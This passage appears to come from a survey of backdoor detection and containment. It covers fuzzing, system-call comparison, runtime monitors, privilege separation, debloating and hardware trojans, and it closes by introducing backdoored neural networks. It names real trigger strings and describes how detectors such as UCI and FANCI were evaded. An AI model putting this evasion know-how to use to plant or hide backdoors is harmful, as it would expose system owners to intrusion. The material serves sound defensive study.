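Some devices output enough information to work out the secret. For example, a device might print its serial number before the login and accept a password computed from that number. Firmalice treats everything the device outputs before receiving any input as known to the attacker. In this example, Firmalice produces a function that computes the password from the printed text.

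### Three devices and an unexpected result

The developers tested Firmalice on three devices, for each of which somebody had already reported a backdoor:

| Device | Policy | Blocks in program | Blocks in slice | Total time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider ION 8600 electricity meter | output "Access Granted" | 74,808 | 1,144 | 51 minutes | no bypass |
| 3S Vision camera | output "Image Type:" | 10,354 | 212 | 31 minutes | web request with fixed user name and password |
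| Dell 1130n printer | access to the settings in memory | 151,005 | 532 | 12 hours | packet with a fixed password |

The printer's backdoor uses SNMP, a protocol for managing devices over a network, and works even if the owner has turned SNMP off. The method is feasible because symbolic execution only had to analyze the slices, which made up less than 1 percent of the printer's code.

The result for the meter surprised Firmalice's developers. A security researcher had presented the meter's backdoor at a conference, and the manufacturer had acknowledged it, so the developers assumed that Firmalice had missed something. They spent considerable time reading the firmware by hand and trying the attack on a real meter, and found that the fixed password worked only for someone who had already logged in with valid credentials. The researcher confirmed that they had misunderstood his presentation.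 Firmalice had correctly determined that a stranger could not get in.

Three devices are too few to estimate how often the tool is right. The developers tested only three because each device needs its own policy. They suggest that the deciders and handlers found by Weasel could serve as policies, which would remove some of this work. They chose backdoors that were already public so that describing them would not endanger users.

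A policy based on output also covers only the login code that produces that output. *Through the Authentication Maze* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a device whose web server supports two login methods. One writes "login success" when it accepts a user, so Firmalice would recognise it, but the other writes no such message. An attacker could get in by sending a request that mixed parts of both methods, because neither method then checked the password.

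Their own tool, AuthSpark, finds the checks by comparing recordings of successful and failed logins, as Weasel does. It then traces the result of each check to the code that runs only if the check succeeds, and automatically generates many requests to try to reach that code without passing the check. On firmware from 32 devices, it located 42 of 44 credential checks and detected all 14 known flaws, and it found six new ones in the latest firmware. Like Firmalice, AuthSpark looks for any way around a login, so it finds ordinary mistakes as well as backdoors.

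Firmalice's test misses some backdoors. If a program compares a hash of the password with a fixed hash, the solver would have to reverse the hash function to find the password, which is infeasible for a secure hash. If the backdoor accepts any number divisible by 10, the path has many solutions and looks like a genuine login. To save time, Firmalice also replaces 49 common library functions with short descriptions of what they do, so it would miss a backdoor inside one of them.

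### Why fuzzing misses backdoors

Fuzzing, which doesn't need a policy or a target, runs a program on very many automatically generated inputs and checks whether anything goes wrong. AFL++, one of the most widely used fuzzers, starts from a few example inputs, called seeds, and makes small random changes to them. Whenever a changed input makes the program take a jump in its code that it did not take on earlier inputs, AFL++ keeps that input as a new seed. It gradually reaches parts of the program that the original seeds did not.

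Fixed passwords used to stop this process. The text "let_me_in" has nine characters, and a byte has 256 possible values, so blind guessing would take on the order of 10²¹ attempts. Newer fuzzers split the comparison into nine comparisons of one byte each. A guess that starts with "l" reaches a new jump, so the fuzzer keeps it and works on the second character. With 256 values per position, the fuzzer needs at most 2,304 guesses.

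Even so, an ordinary fuzzer could enter "let_me_in", receive a root shell and carry on without reporting anything, because a well-made backdoor doesn't crash the program. To notice a fault, a fuzzer needs a test oracle, a rule that decides whether a run went wrong. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in practice this rule is still largely whether the program crashed.

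Metamorphic testing applies a more sensitive rule by comparing the results of related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct result for each one. For example, a shop's search for "red shoes" should not return more items than its search for "shoes". If it does, the tester has found a bug without knowing what the shop sells. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes such relations as partial specifications, because each defines one condition that must hold rather than everything the program should do.

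### Comparing similar inputs

Kokkonis and colleagues found a relation of this kind for backdoors and built it into their tool ROSA, which uses AFL++ to generate inputs. They group a program's inputs into families, and the inputs in each family should have similar effects outside the program. For example, all wrong passwords for sudo belong to one family because they should all produce an error message. If one produces something else, the program may contain a backdoor.

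ROSA observes these effects through system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to read a file, open a connection or start another program. A backdoor must make such calls to do anything useful outside its own program.

Sorting inputs into families by hand is impractical for a program with many options, so ROSA estimates which inputs belong together from the code they execute. It first fuzzes the program for a minute and saves one input for each new combination of jumps. A backdoor responds to so few inputs that the fuzzer is unlikely to trigger it this early. ROSA then fuzzes for hours and matches each new input with the saved input whose jumps are most similar. It reports the new input if the two runs used different types of system call.

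An invented and much simplified version of sudo shows how the matching works. Suppose that the program has seven jumps of interest:

```
1  read the password              5  run the command
2  genuine check fails            6  print the help text
3  input equals "let_me_in"       7  genuine check succeeds
4  print an error message
```

The first phase has saved inputs A and B, and in the second phase the fuzzer comes up with the secret password:

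| Input | Jumps | System calls |
|---|---|---|
| A: wrong password "test" | 1, 2, 4 | read, write |
| B: request for help | 6 | write |
| New: "let_me_in" | 1, 2, 3, 5 | read, setuid, execve |

The distance between two inputs is the number of jumps the program takes for one but not the other. The new input differs from A in three jumps (3, 4 and 5) and from B in five (1, 2, 3, 5 and 6), so ROSA compares it with A. Input A made the program write a message. The new input made it change user (setuid) and start another program (execve) instead, so ROSA reports the new input.

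The outcome could change if the first phase had saved a genuine login. That input, C, would take jumps 1, 5 and 7 and make the same system calls as "let_me_in". It would differ from the new input in three jumps (2, 3 and 7), the same number as A, so the two would tie. In a tie, ROSA reports an input only if its system calls differ from those of both candidates, so here it would report nothing. The paper's illustration avoids this problem by using only wrong passwords. Supplying a valid password may help the fuzzer reach more code but could also make this kind of backdoor harder to recognise.

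The length of the first phase is a compromise for similar reasons. If it is too short, ROSA lacks suitable saved inputs to compare with many harmless inputs and raises false alarms. If it is too long, the fuzzer may trigger the backdoor and save the secret input as normal. In tests with lengths from 30 seconds to 20 minutes, ROSA found the backdoor in at least 72 percent of runs at every setting. With the one-minute setting, the fuzzer saved secret inputs as normal in 5.56 percent of runs, but this never prevented detection, because most backdoors open for inputs from several families.

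An analyst still has to check each report, which takes about two minutes on average. They run both inputs again under a tool that prints system calls and look at the calls that differ. For the altered ProFTPD, these calls create a new process, set its user and group to root, and start the command shell /bin/sh. The input that caused them contains the line "HELP ACIDBITCHEZ". An analyst can recognise a backdoor from this without reading any machine code.

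### Seventeen backdoors

To test ROSA, Kokkonis and colleagues needed programs with working backdoors. They followed up 15 published reports but could not obtain samples for four, and two more needed their original hardware to run. They also excluded the TRENDnet router, where Thomas and colleagues had used Stringer to find a fixed user name and password. This login turned out to be a workaround for owners who leave their login details empty, not a backdoor.

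The resulting benchmark, ROSARUM, contains 17 backdoors. Seven are authentic, from four routers, PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. The other ten are synthetic, including the altered sudo. A researcher who had not worked on ROSA planted the remaining nine in programs commonly used to test fuzzers, and ROSA's developers searched for them without knowing how they worked.

They ran ROSA ten times on each program, for eight hours each time. These are the results for the authentic backdoors and sudo, with Stringer's for comparison:

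| Program | Successful runs | Average time to find it | Inputs to check | Found by Stringer | Strings to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linksys router | 10 of 10 | 1 min | 1 | no | 0 |
| Tenda router | 10 of 10 | 4 min | 2 | no | 290 |
| vsFTPd | 10 of 10 | 6 min | 4 | no | 117 |
| sudo | 10 of 10 | 8 min | 1 | no | 137 |
| D-Link router | 10 of 10 | 15 min | 9 | no | 113 |
| PHP | 9 of 10 | 2 h 4 min | 8 | yes | 573 |
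| ProFTPD | 6 of 10 | 3 h 38 min | 8 | yes | 314 |
| Belkin router, usual seeds | 0 of 10 | none found | 4 | no | 0 |
| Belkin router, special seeds | 7 of 10 | 3 h 49 min | 5 | no | 0 |

ROSA found all 17 backdoors at least once, in an hour and a half on average, and left about seven suspicious inputs per program to check by hand. One of the backdoors, in a Belkin router, opens when a request contains a secret web address. ROSA found it only after the testers replaced the usual seeds with short requests containing little except an address. Someone who didn't already suspect the address might have stopped after ten failed runs.

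Counting both sets of Belkin runs, 156 of 180 succeeded. In all 24 failures, the fuzzer never generated an input that opened the backdoor. Whenever it did generate one, ROSA detected it. Comparing system calls therefore works well on this benchmark, and the weak point is generating the right input.

Stringer found only four of the 17 backdoors and left an average of 308 strings to check, 44 times as many items as ROSA, but it was nearly 2,000 times faster. It missed "let_me_in" in sudo, perhaps because it scores strings by how much code depends on them, and the payload there is a single assignment. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Stringer, which looks for one kind of trigger, while ROSA's makers assembled the benchmark to cover many kinds of backdoor. But a string takes longer to check than an input, because the analyst has to find it in the machine code and work out what it does. ROSA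 was not compared with Weasel, Firmalice or HumIDIFy, because none was both available and still working.

Most of the 17 triggers are simple. The program looks for a secret word, a particular value in an image file or a smiley in a user name, and modern fuzzers are good at getting past such comparisons. A backdoor that first computes a hash of the input, or waits for a long sequence of events, would be much harder to open. ROSA cannot open the XZ backdoor, because the fuzzer would have to forge the attacker's signature. Kokkonis and colleagues therefore left it out of the benchmark, so the success rate does not cover backdoors protected by cryptography. To detect these, an analyst needs evidence other than a working input. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, the language model GPT-5 correctly judged the altered XZ library malicious from a summary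 of how its machine code differed from an earlier version's.

Ten of the 17 backdoors are also artificial, but the outside researcher's blind test makes them better evidence than examples the developers had written for themselves. Several use only types of system call that harmless inputs to the same program also use. ROSA still found them because the combination of calls was unusual for inputs that took a similar route through the code.

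### Comparing a new version with the last one

ROSA suits a thorough inspection, such as one before a company installs a new router, but it is too slow for a project that changes every day. Many projects run automatic tests on each commit, which is called continuous integration, and usually allow about ten minutes for fuzzing. A false alarm at that stage delays everyone's work.

For this situation, Kokkonis and colleagues developed Lily, which uses the fact that a trusted earlier version of the program exists. Lily records the set of system call types that the program uses in each run. It reports a set only if it is new since the last version and atypical of the current one:

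| | Typical of the current version | Atypical of the current version |
|---|---|---|
| **Last version did the same** | ignore | ignore |
| **Last version did not** | ignore | report |

To find out what is typical, Lily runs the new version on inputs that the fuzzer saved while testing earlier versions. If a developer makes a program write a log file every time it starts, the behaviour is new, but every saved input produces it, so Lily ignores it. An odd reaction to a damaged file is atypical, but if the last version reacted the same way, the latest change did not cause it. A backdoor is normally both new and atypical, because its code was just added and none of the saved inputs contains the secret. A harmless new feature that only unusual inputs reach can also be both, so some false alarms are unavoidable.

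When Lily finds a suspicious input, it traces which changed lines ran on that input and which lines made the unusual system calls. The altered vsFTPd differs from the previous release by 1,407 lines in five files. Lily's report highlights seven lines in one file that show the program opening a network port and starting a command prompt for whoever connects. In releases with up to two million changed lines, the reports averaged no more than 12 lines.

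The tests used 13 open-source programs from ROSARUM and repeated each ten-minute run 20 times:

| Changes tested | Number | Share of runs in which Lily raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits with a backdoor | 13 | 90% |
| Releases with a backdoor | 50 | 83% |
| Safe commits | 432 | 0.2% |
| Safe releases | 50 | 4.3% |

Both conditions are necessary for this result. Lily raised false alarms on 10 percent of safe commits and 58 percent of safe releases when it reported everything new, and on 14 and 20 percent when it reported everything atypical. Of the 43 false alarms on releases, 40 came from two releases of the sound library libsndfile, which Lily flagged in every run.

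Lily detected every planted backdoor in at least some of the 20 runs. But a project would probably run it only once per commit, with about a one in ten chance of missing a backdoor. The 63 altered commits and releases contain only 13 different backdoors, and only those from PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd are real. Lily caught the PHP commit in 16 of 20 runs. The ProFTPD and vsFTPd attackers replaced archives on a download server, so tests on the projects' own commits would not have detected the change. To catch these backdoors, a distribution would have had to run Lily on the releases it downloaded.

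Backdoors are so rare that nearly every alarm would be false, even with a false alarm rate as low as 0.2 percent. PHP's repository has received 70,810 commits since 2011. At the average rate, Lily would have raised about 140 false alarms in that time, against one known attack. The real number might well be higher, since large merges in PHP caused 12 of the 17 false alarms on commits. Because each report is only a few lines long, that many false alarms seems acceptable for a large project.

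The main limit is again code that the fuzzer doesn't reach. To be fuzzed, a project needs a harness, a small program that passes the generated inputs to the code under test. Across 337 commits that changed code, the fuzzer covered on average only about 32 percent of the lines it could have reached. This was mainly because the harnesses were old, which is also why Lily caught the backdoors in old releases of ProFTPD, libpng and libsndfile in fewer than half of its runs. With current harnesses, coverage of changed code is typically almost complete.

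Kokkonis and colleagues also studied how an attacker who knows about Lily might evade it. They conclude that evasion is possible in principle but takes a lot of effort, may fail, and increases the risk of exposure. A hardened mode blocks one of the methods they examined but raises the false alarm rate to 3 percent for commits and 18 percent for releases, so they recommend it for occasional spot checks.

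### Checking each access in use

Nobody has to guess the secret input if a monitor watches the program while the attacker uses it. Brechelmacher, Ničković and colleagues, in *Differential Property Monitoring for Backdoor Detection* (2024), start from a rule that should hold in any system without a backdoor:

```
for every user and every resource, always:
    access(user, resource)  =>  permission(user, resource)
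```

The arrow means that whenever the left side is true, the right side must be true. The rule is too general to apply directly, so someone has to define access and permission for each program. For the OpenSSH server, an obvious choice is that the function that starts a user's session may run only if the function that checks the user's credentials has finished successfully.

That version of the rule would have missed the XZ backdoor. The altered library runs the attacker's command during the credential check, before the server starts a session. The attacker never needs a session, so the attack doesn't break the rule.

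Brechelmacher and colleagues therefore rewrote it. In the revised version, a server process may start another program only after a successful check of a password or of an RSA key, a common type of login key. They tested the rule on a recording of three connections:

| Connection | Recorded events | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1306 | password accepted, then program started | allowed |
| 1329 | program started | violation |
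| 1495 | RSA key accepted, then program started | allowed |

Connection 1329 was the one that used the backdoor. The monitor could detect it without knowing the trigger, so the signature that defeats a fuzzer did not stop the monitor. It helped, however, that the people who wrote the rule already knew how the backdoor worked. Their first version had looked sensible, and they saw what it left out only because they knew the attack.

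The revised rule also flagged an ordinary login with an Ed25519 key, a newer type missing from its list. OpenSSH supports about a dozen ways to log in, and each one left off the list causes false alarms. The paper's remedy is to run the old and new versions of a rule side by side and examine each connection on which they disagree. This revealed the omission, because the Ed25519 login satisfied the first rule but violated the second.

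A monitor also depends on reports from code that the attacker may have altered. In another test, Brechelmacher and colleagues planted a fixed password in the authentication function of PAM, a component that many Linux programs use for logins. A rule that relied on this function to report whether a login had succeeded could not detect the backdoor. They replaced it with a rule that compared the entered password with the stored hash for that user. When the first rule accepted a login and the second rejected it, the fault had to be in the authentication function.

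Like Zhang and Paxson's traffic monitor, this method detects a backdoor only when somebody uses it. By the time the monitor reports a violation, the server has already called the function that starts the intruder's program. Preventing the damage requires blocking that call.

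## Removing and isolating code a backdoor could use

Closing ports, withdrawing privileges and deleting unneeded code can limit a backdoor that nobody has found. In *Attack Surface*, an article for Windows programmers, Michael Howard argues that most code eventually fails, however much care goes into it. He recommends running less code, letting fewer untrusted users reach it and giving it fewer privileges. His rule of thumb is to turn off any feature that fewer than 80 percent of users need, and to make it easy to turn on again.

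### Measuring the attack surface

Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (2003), proposed counting a system's attack opportunities instead of its known bugs, which gives a way to judge how much removing code helps. They considered the programs and data an attacker could target or use, the channels that lead to them, and the access rights that protect them. They applied the method to seven versions of Windows, counting features such as open ports, enabled accounts and services that run with full system rights. The resulting figure only allows comparisons of how exposed similar systems are, such as two versions of Windows, and doesn't establish that either is safe.

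Manadhata and Wing later replaced the Windows checklist with a definition that fits any system. They count three kinds of resource: methods, which are functions that exchange data with the outside; channels, such as network ports; and data items, such as files that both the system and an outsider can use. Each resource r contributes its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it:

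```
der(r)          =  damage potential of r / effort to use r

attack surface  =  ( sum of der(m),  sum of der(c),  sum of der(d) )
                     all methods m   all channels c  all data items d
```

How much damage an attacker could do through a method depends on the privileges it runs with, and how much effort the attack takes depends on the access rights the attacker must first obtain. The analyst assigns numbers to both. The result has three parts rather than one total because nobody knows how many files are as dangerous as one port.

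A hypothetical router has a web server for its settings page and a Telnet server left over from development. The analyst assigns a damage potential of 5 to root privileges, 3 to a limited account, and 1 to all channels and files. The effort is 1 for a resource that anyone can reach and 5 for one that requires an administrator's login.

| Resource | Belongs to | Damage potential | Effort | Ratio |
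|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method: show a page | web server | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Method: change a setting | web server | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Method: read a login | Telnet server | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Method: run a command | Telnet server | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Channel: TCP port 80 | web server | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Channel: TCP port 23 | Telnet server | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data: settings file | web server | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Data: welcome text | Telnet server | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

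Removing the Telnet server reduces the router's attack surface from (10, 2, 0.4) to (4, 1, 0.2). The Telnet login alone accounted for half of the original methods total because it runs as root and reads input from unauthenticated users.

Removing a service only takes terms out of the sums, so the exact numbers don't matter much in this comparison. They matter more in a comparison between two products. Manadhata and Wing measured two FTP servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD. ProFTPD scored lower on methods (313 against 392) but slightly higher on data (18.9 against 17.6), and the two tied on channels. A buyer has to decide whether the difference in methods or the difference in data matters more.

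Suppose the router's web server also contains a hidden command server on a UDP port, like the one in the Tenda router. An analyst working from the manual will still get (4, 1, 0.2). The true figure is (9, 2, 0.2), because a function that runs as root and that anyone can reach adds 5 to the methods, and its port adds 1 to the channels. The metric covers only the entry points the analyst knows about, and a backdoor's owner relies on keeping it secret.

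A count based on the source code is better than one based on the manual. Manadhata and Wing look for functions that receive outside data, which would find the function that reads the UDP packets. This search would not reveal the secret word in the altered ProFTPD, because the word arrives through the ordinary HELP command, and the function that handles HELP is on the list with or without the backdoor.

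### Least privilege

Limiting what the code behind an entry point can do helps in case that code hides a backdoor. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

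An audit can't guarantee that it has found every flaw, so a program's design should limit the harm that an undiscovered one can do. The design notes for vsFTPd apply this principle to file servers and criticise Wu-FTPD, which served even anonymous visitors with a process that typically ran as root.

The ProFTPD backdoor of 2010 opened a root shell when it received a secret word. ProFTPD normally handled commands under a limited account, but it kept the right to return to root for a few tasks that needed it. The operating system therefore allowed the backdoor to switch the process to root before starting the shell. If the process had permanently given up that right, the secret word would have opened a shell with only the limited account's rights.

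ProFTPD could not simply give up root, because a file server has to check passwords and then act for whichever user has logged in. Both require high privileges on a Unix system.

### Splitting a server in two

One way out is to divide the server. Automation Systems Group's *Secure Software Programming*, a set of lecture slides, recommends two programs: one can be large and untrusted, while a small one performs the critical operations. The slides refer readers to the best-known example, which Niels Provos, Markus Friedl and Peter Honeyman described in 2003 in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*. They divided the OpenSSH server into a privileged process, the monitor, and an unprivileged child process for each connection:

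```
client <---> [ child: no privileges, confined to an empty directory ]
                  |                        ^
                  | fixed set of requests  | results
                  v                        |
             [ monitor: runs as root ]
```

The child negotiates the encryption and interprets everything the client sends. When it needs a privileged operation, such as a signature with the server's secret key or a password check, it sends the monitor a request. The monitor accepts only a short list of requests, each only at the proper stage of the connection, so the child can't obtain a session by skipping the login. After confirming the login, the monitor starts a new child with the user's rights, and the old child hands over the state of the encrypted connection.

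About two thirds of the OpenSSH code could then run without special privileges. An intruder who exploited a buffer overflow in this code before logging in would control a process in an empty directory with no rights to anything else.

A backdoor in the child would face the same restrictions but could still do harm. The child decrypts the user's password before passing it on, so the backdoor could send a copy to the attacker if the operating system let the child open its own connection. OpenSSH later added a restriction that prevents this on many systems. After the login, a backdoor in the new child could do anything the user could, including reading and deleting the user's files. If the user is an administrator, the backdoor may have access to everything on the machine.

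The monitor gives no protection against a backdoor in its own code. This matters more for backdoors than for bugs, because someone planting a backdoor can choose to put it in the monitor. A bug is wherever a programmer happened to make a mistake, so there is a good chance that it will be in the child, which contains two thirds of the code.

Chris Evans had divided vsFTPd into privileged and unprivileged processes, but the altered version of 2011 still opened a root shell. The attacker put the check for ":)" in a small helper function that looks for spaces in a piece of text. The privileged process calls this function on the user name before it checks the password, so the backdoor ran with root privileges.

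The XZ backdoor also reached the privileged part of sshd. Both the privileged process, called the monitor, and the unprivileged one loaded the altered library. The monitor helps verify login keys, so the attacker's commands could run as root. OpenSSH 10.0, released in April 2025, moved the code that handles users before login into a separate program. This leaves less unneeded code in the privileged program, but a backdoor in a library that both programs load would still be present in both.

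### A server design meant for backdoors

While Provos and colleagues wanted to contain programming errors, Schuster and colleagues assumed that some of the server's developers may be hostile. Their architecture, published in the same year as Weasel, is meant to stop backdoors that raise the privileges of someone who has not logged in. They built an FTP server to show that the design is practical, and they claim protection only under certain assumptions.

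The invented FTP server with the hidden command DBUG shows what a separation of this sort can achieve. Suppose that a small login program decides who the user is and asks the operating system to start a session under that user's account. A much larger program, from a supplier nobody has checked, then handles the commands:

| Backdoor | In an undivided server that runs as root | In the divided server |
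|---|---|---|
| DBUG, in the command program | root shell | shell with the rights of the logged-in user |
| Fixed password, in the command program | access to any account | no effect, because this program does not decide on logins |
| Fixed password, in the login program | access to any account | access to any account |

Someone still has to review the login program, but it is short. The reviewer can ignore the code that lists directories and resumes interrupted transfers, which makes up most of the server.

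The command program could still harm the people who use it, by sending the attacker a copy of every file that passes through it or by adding malicious code to the programs they download. Neither requires extra privileges, because a file server must be able to read the files it serves. The separation also assumes that the operating system keeps the two programs apart. An attacker with a shell under an ordinary account can look for a flaw in the kernel and use it to become root.

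Franz (2008), in *Eliminating Trust From Application Programs By Way Of Software Architecture*, observes that many applications mix security functions with their ordinary work, which makes the trusted code unnecessarily large and expensive to audit. He proposes a design that deals with some of the leaks by keeping all secrets inside a trusted virtual machine, a program that runs other programs and controls what they can do. The application can then be completely untrusted, even if it works with secrets. The virtual machine has to be sound, but many applications can share it, so one careful review could serve them all.

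### Deleting what nobody uses

Debloating removes code that the user doesn't need, which may include a backdoor. Kurmus and colleagues, for example, tailored an operating system kernel in this way. Isolation leaves the backdoor in place but limits its effects.

*A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) distinguishes code that no user of a program needs from code that only some users need. The most common example of code that nobody needs is library code that a program loads but never calls. One such library was liblzma, which sshd loaded only as a side effect of reporting to systemd. Since version 9.8 (July 2024), OpenSSH has sent these reports with a little of its own code. A server built this way doesn't need to load liblzma, so a backdoor in the library can't reach it by that route. Deleting only the library functions that sshd never called might not have been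 enough, because the liblzma backdoor's first steps ran automatically while the library was loading.

Features that only some people use are harder to remove, because somebody has to specify which ones to keep. *Effective Program Debloating via Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presented Chisel, a tool that takes this specification as a script. The script compiles the program, runs it on the user's test cases and reports whether all the results are right. Chisel deletes parts of the source code, runs the script again and keeps the deletion if the tests still pass.

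Here is a slightly different version of the altered password check in sudo:

```
check(password):
A    if length(password) > 80:          return FAIL
B    if password == "let_me_in":        return SUCCESS
C    if not genuine_check(password):    return FAIL
D    return SUCCESS
```

Line A is there because genuine_check copies the password into a space of 80 characters. The script contains two tests: the function must accept the right password and refuse a wrong one. Like delta debugging, on which it builds, Chisel starts with large pieces and moves on to smaller ones:

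| Lines deleted | Right password | Wrong password | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | refused | refused | restore C and D |
| A and B | accepted | refused | leave A and B out |
| A, B and C | accepted | accepted | restore C |
| A, B and D | refused | refused | restore D |

Only lines C and D remain. Chisel removed the backdoor without anyone having to find it first, but it also removed the length check, so a password of more than 80 characters now causes a buffer overflow. It deleted both lines because neither affected the result of a test. If the script had not included a wrong password, Chisel would have deleted line C as well and produced a login that admits everybody.

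In a program with thousands of lines, most deletions leave code that doesn't compile, for example because they remove the declaration of a variable that is still in use. Testing them all would take too long, so Chisel learns from each attempt which deletions are likely to fail and tries the more promising ones first. It stops when removing any single remaining statement would make the script fail, a property called 1-minimality.

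Heo and colleagues tested Chisel on ten Unix utilities of 13,000 to 90,000 lines of code each. They report that it removed all the unwanted functions. Chisel finished on every program, while two earlier tools reached the 12-hour time limit on some of them, C-Reduce on six and Perses on two. Where the other tools finished, Chisel was up to 7.1 times as fast as C-Reduce and up to 3.7 times as fast as Perses.

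According to Chisel's website, the reduced program is correct with respect to the specification "and is therefore robust". It is correct in that sense by construction, but the missing length check shows that this doesn't make it robust. The instructions for writing scripts advise users to include any corner cases they know about, which helps with those cases, but an attacker will try others.

*Improving Program Debloating with 1-DU Chain Minimality* compares Chisel with a more cautious tool, Razor, on utilities such as grep, gzip and tar. According to the paper's summary, four of the programs that Chisel had reduced crashed, and Chisel could bring back vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed. Reintroducing vulnerabilities is to be expected, because a fix is often a single check that ordinary inputs never trigger. Razor avoids this by also keeping code related to what the tests executed,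 but it made the programs only 54 percent smaller, and four of them crashed as well. These results come from the developers of a competing tool, who had an interest in finding weaknesses.

The broader evaluation reached similar conclusions without promoting a tool of its own. It tested ten debloating tools on 20 programs. For programs of medium or high complexity, only 22 percent of attempts produced a usable result. After fuzzing was used to compare the reduced programs with the originals, only 13 percent of all attempts were found to have produced a program that was both correct and robust. That rate is far too low for an owner to put a router's debloated web server back into service without careful testing.

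### Fragments and functions

Debloating papers often claim a security benefit, but most of them address an attack that doesn't use a backdoor. An intruder who has found a buffer overflow may not be able to run new code, because modern processors can block the execution of memory that holds data. The intruder can instead chain short fragments of the program's existing code, called gadgets, each of which ends by jumping to an address the intruder chooses. A smaller program usually has fewer gadgets, so researchers count them before and after debloating.

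The gadget count is a poor guide even for its intended purpose. Michael Brown and Santosh Pande showed in 2019 that a debloated program can have far fewer gadgets and still have all the ones an attacker needs. It may even have new ones that are useful to an attacker, because the compiler arranges the remaining code differently.

The number of gadgets is irrelevant to a backdoor such as "let_me_in", because the attacker needs only the two added lines. A tool could remove 90 percent of sudo's gadgets without touching those lines, or remove the lines and leave the number of gadgets almost unchanged. Gadgets matter more for a backdoor like the one Andriesse and Bos built into Nginx, because its payload consists of prepared fragments, but even then the attacker needs only a few particular fragments to remain in the program.

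Xin, Kim and colleagues, in *Program Debloating via Stochastic Optimization* (2020), criticise the focus on size. Their method also accounts for a reduced program's attack surface and how well it handles untested inputs. Users set the weight of each aim. These aims conflict directly in a defence against backdoors, because a program that handles untested inputs as the original did may also respond to the backdoor's secret input as the original did.

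### Unused circuits

Hardware researchers examined the link between unused and malicious circuitry more closely. Chip designers describe a circuit in a language similar to a programming language, then simulate it on many test inputs before manufacture. In 2010, Matthew Hicks and colleagues proposed unused circuit identification (UCI), which treats any part of the design that the tests never use as suspect.

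An invented example is a signal that tells the processor whether a program has supervisor rights, the hardware equivalent of root. An attacker has added a condition:

```
mode_out  =  SUPERVISOR    if data == secret value
             mode_in       otherwise
```

UCI records the values of pairs of connected signals during the tests. If no test uses the secret value, mode_out always equals mode_in, so a plain wire between the two would have passed every test. UCI therefore reports the logic between them as suspect.

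Their system, BlueChip, then disables the suspect logic. Some of it will be legitimate, since tests don't cover everything a processor can do. BlueChip therefore adds hardware that detects when a program needs the missing logic and triggers trusted software, which computes the result the instruction should have produced. Disabling legitimate logic slows the processor somewhat but doesn't break it. Debloating tools such as Chisel have no such fallback, so the user of a reduced program discovers that a function is missing when the program fails. BlueChip stopped all the hardware attacks that Hicks and colleagues tried, with little loss of speed.

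A year later Hicks was among the researchers who showed how to get around UCI. Cynthia Sturton, Hicks and colleagues published *Defeating UCI*, in which they looked for circuits that contain a backdoor but have no pair of signals that UCI would report. A small invented case shows that this is possible. Suppose two independent checks can each object to a memory access, and the processor must block the access if either does. The correct circuit is an OR gate. The attacker replaces it with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only if exactly one input is 1:

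| Check 1 objects | Check 2 objects | Correct output (OR) | Altered output (XOR) | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (block) | 0 (allow) | no |

If the tests never include an access that breaks both rules, the altered circuit passes all of them. UCI finds nothing either, because the gate's output differs from the first input in the second row and from the second input in the third, so no wire could replace the gate. Although the tests use the whole circuit, it still lets in anyone who knows to break both rules at once.

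Sturton and colleagues found their circuits by using a computer to search every possible small circuit of a certain class. They used the results to build a backdoor into an open-source processor. The backdoor let any ordinary program gain supervisor rights by performing a secret sequence of operations, which they called a knock.

In software, an attacker can also fold a backdoor into a calculation that every run performs, as the XOR gate does, so that a tool like Chisel has no separate line to delete. The attacker may also be able to influence the tests. Jia Tan had permission to add test files to XZ, and a maintainer in that position could write a test that runs the code around a backdoor without triggering it. Legitimate code, especially code that handles errors and attacks, often goes unused for years. If tests never run a piece of code, that is a good reason to inspect it and sometimes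 a reason to disable it, but it is weak evidence that somebody planted it. Researchers have had the same difficulty when pruning parts of neural networks that stay inactive on ordinary inputs.

Later hardware tools relied less on simple comparisons between signals. FANCI, which Adam Waksman and colleagues presented in 2013, needs no tests. It looks for inputs that hardly ever affect a circuit's output, as happens when a backdoor responds to only one secret value among billions. In 2014, *DeTrust*, by Jie Zhang and colleagues, showed how to evade FANCI by spreading the trigger over many clock cycles. Each small part of the circuit then responds to its inputs often enough to look normal, and only the right sequence activates the backdoor.

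## How the idea was carried over to machine learning models

Each of the backdoors described so far is a part that an analyst could identify in the finished system, such as a comparison, an extra service or a few logic gates. A neural network has far fewer parts that can be identified this way. It is a long calculation. A designer sets the steps, but the numbers used in them, called weights, come from training. A training program feeds the network examples with the right answers, called labels, and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error. A network that recognises road signs may have millions of weights that nobody chose individually, and nobody can say what most of them do.

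An attacker can use training to make a network behave normally except when its input contains a chosen trigger. Researchers call the result a model backdoor or a neural Trojan.

### How networks came to have "backdoors"

In the year that Schuster and Holz presented Weasel, Geigel (2013) published a proof of concept for a "neural network Trojan". Towards Data Science's *Neural Trojan attacks and how you can help* describes it as the first attack of its kind. The attack needs both a compromised dataset and modified program code. The attacker encodes a harmful program in the network's weights, alongside what the network has learned for its intended task. When the trained network receives one specific input, the modified code interprets the stored data as a payload. This is still close to a code-level backdoor because, although the network recognises the trigger and stores the payload, ordinary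 code has to run it.

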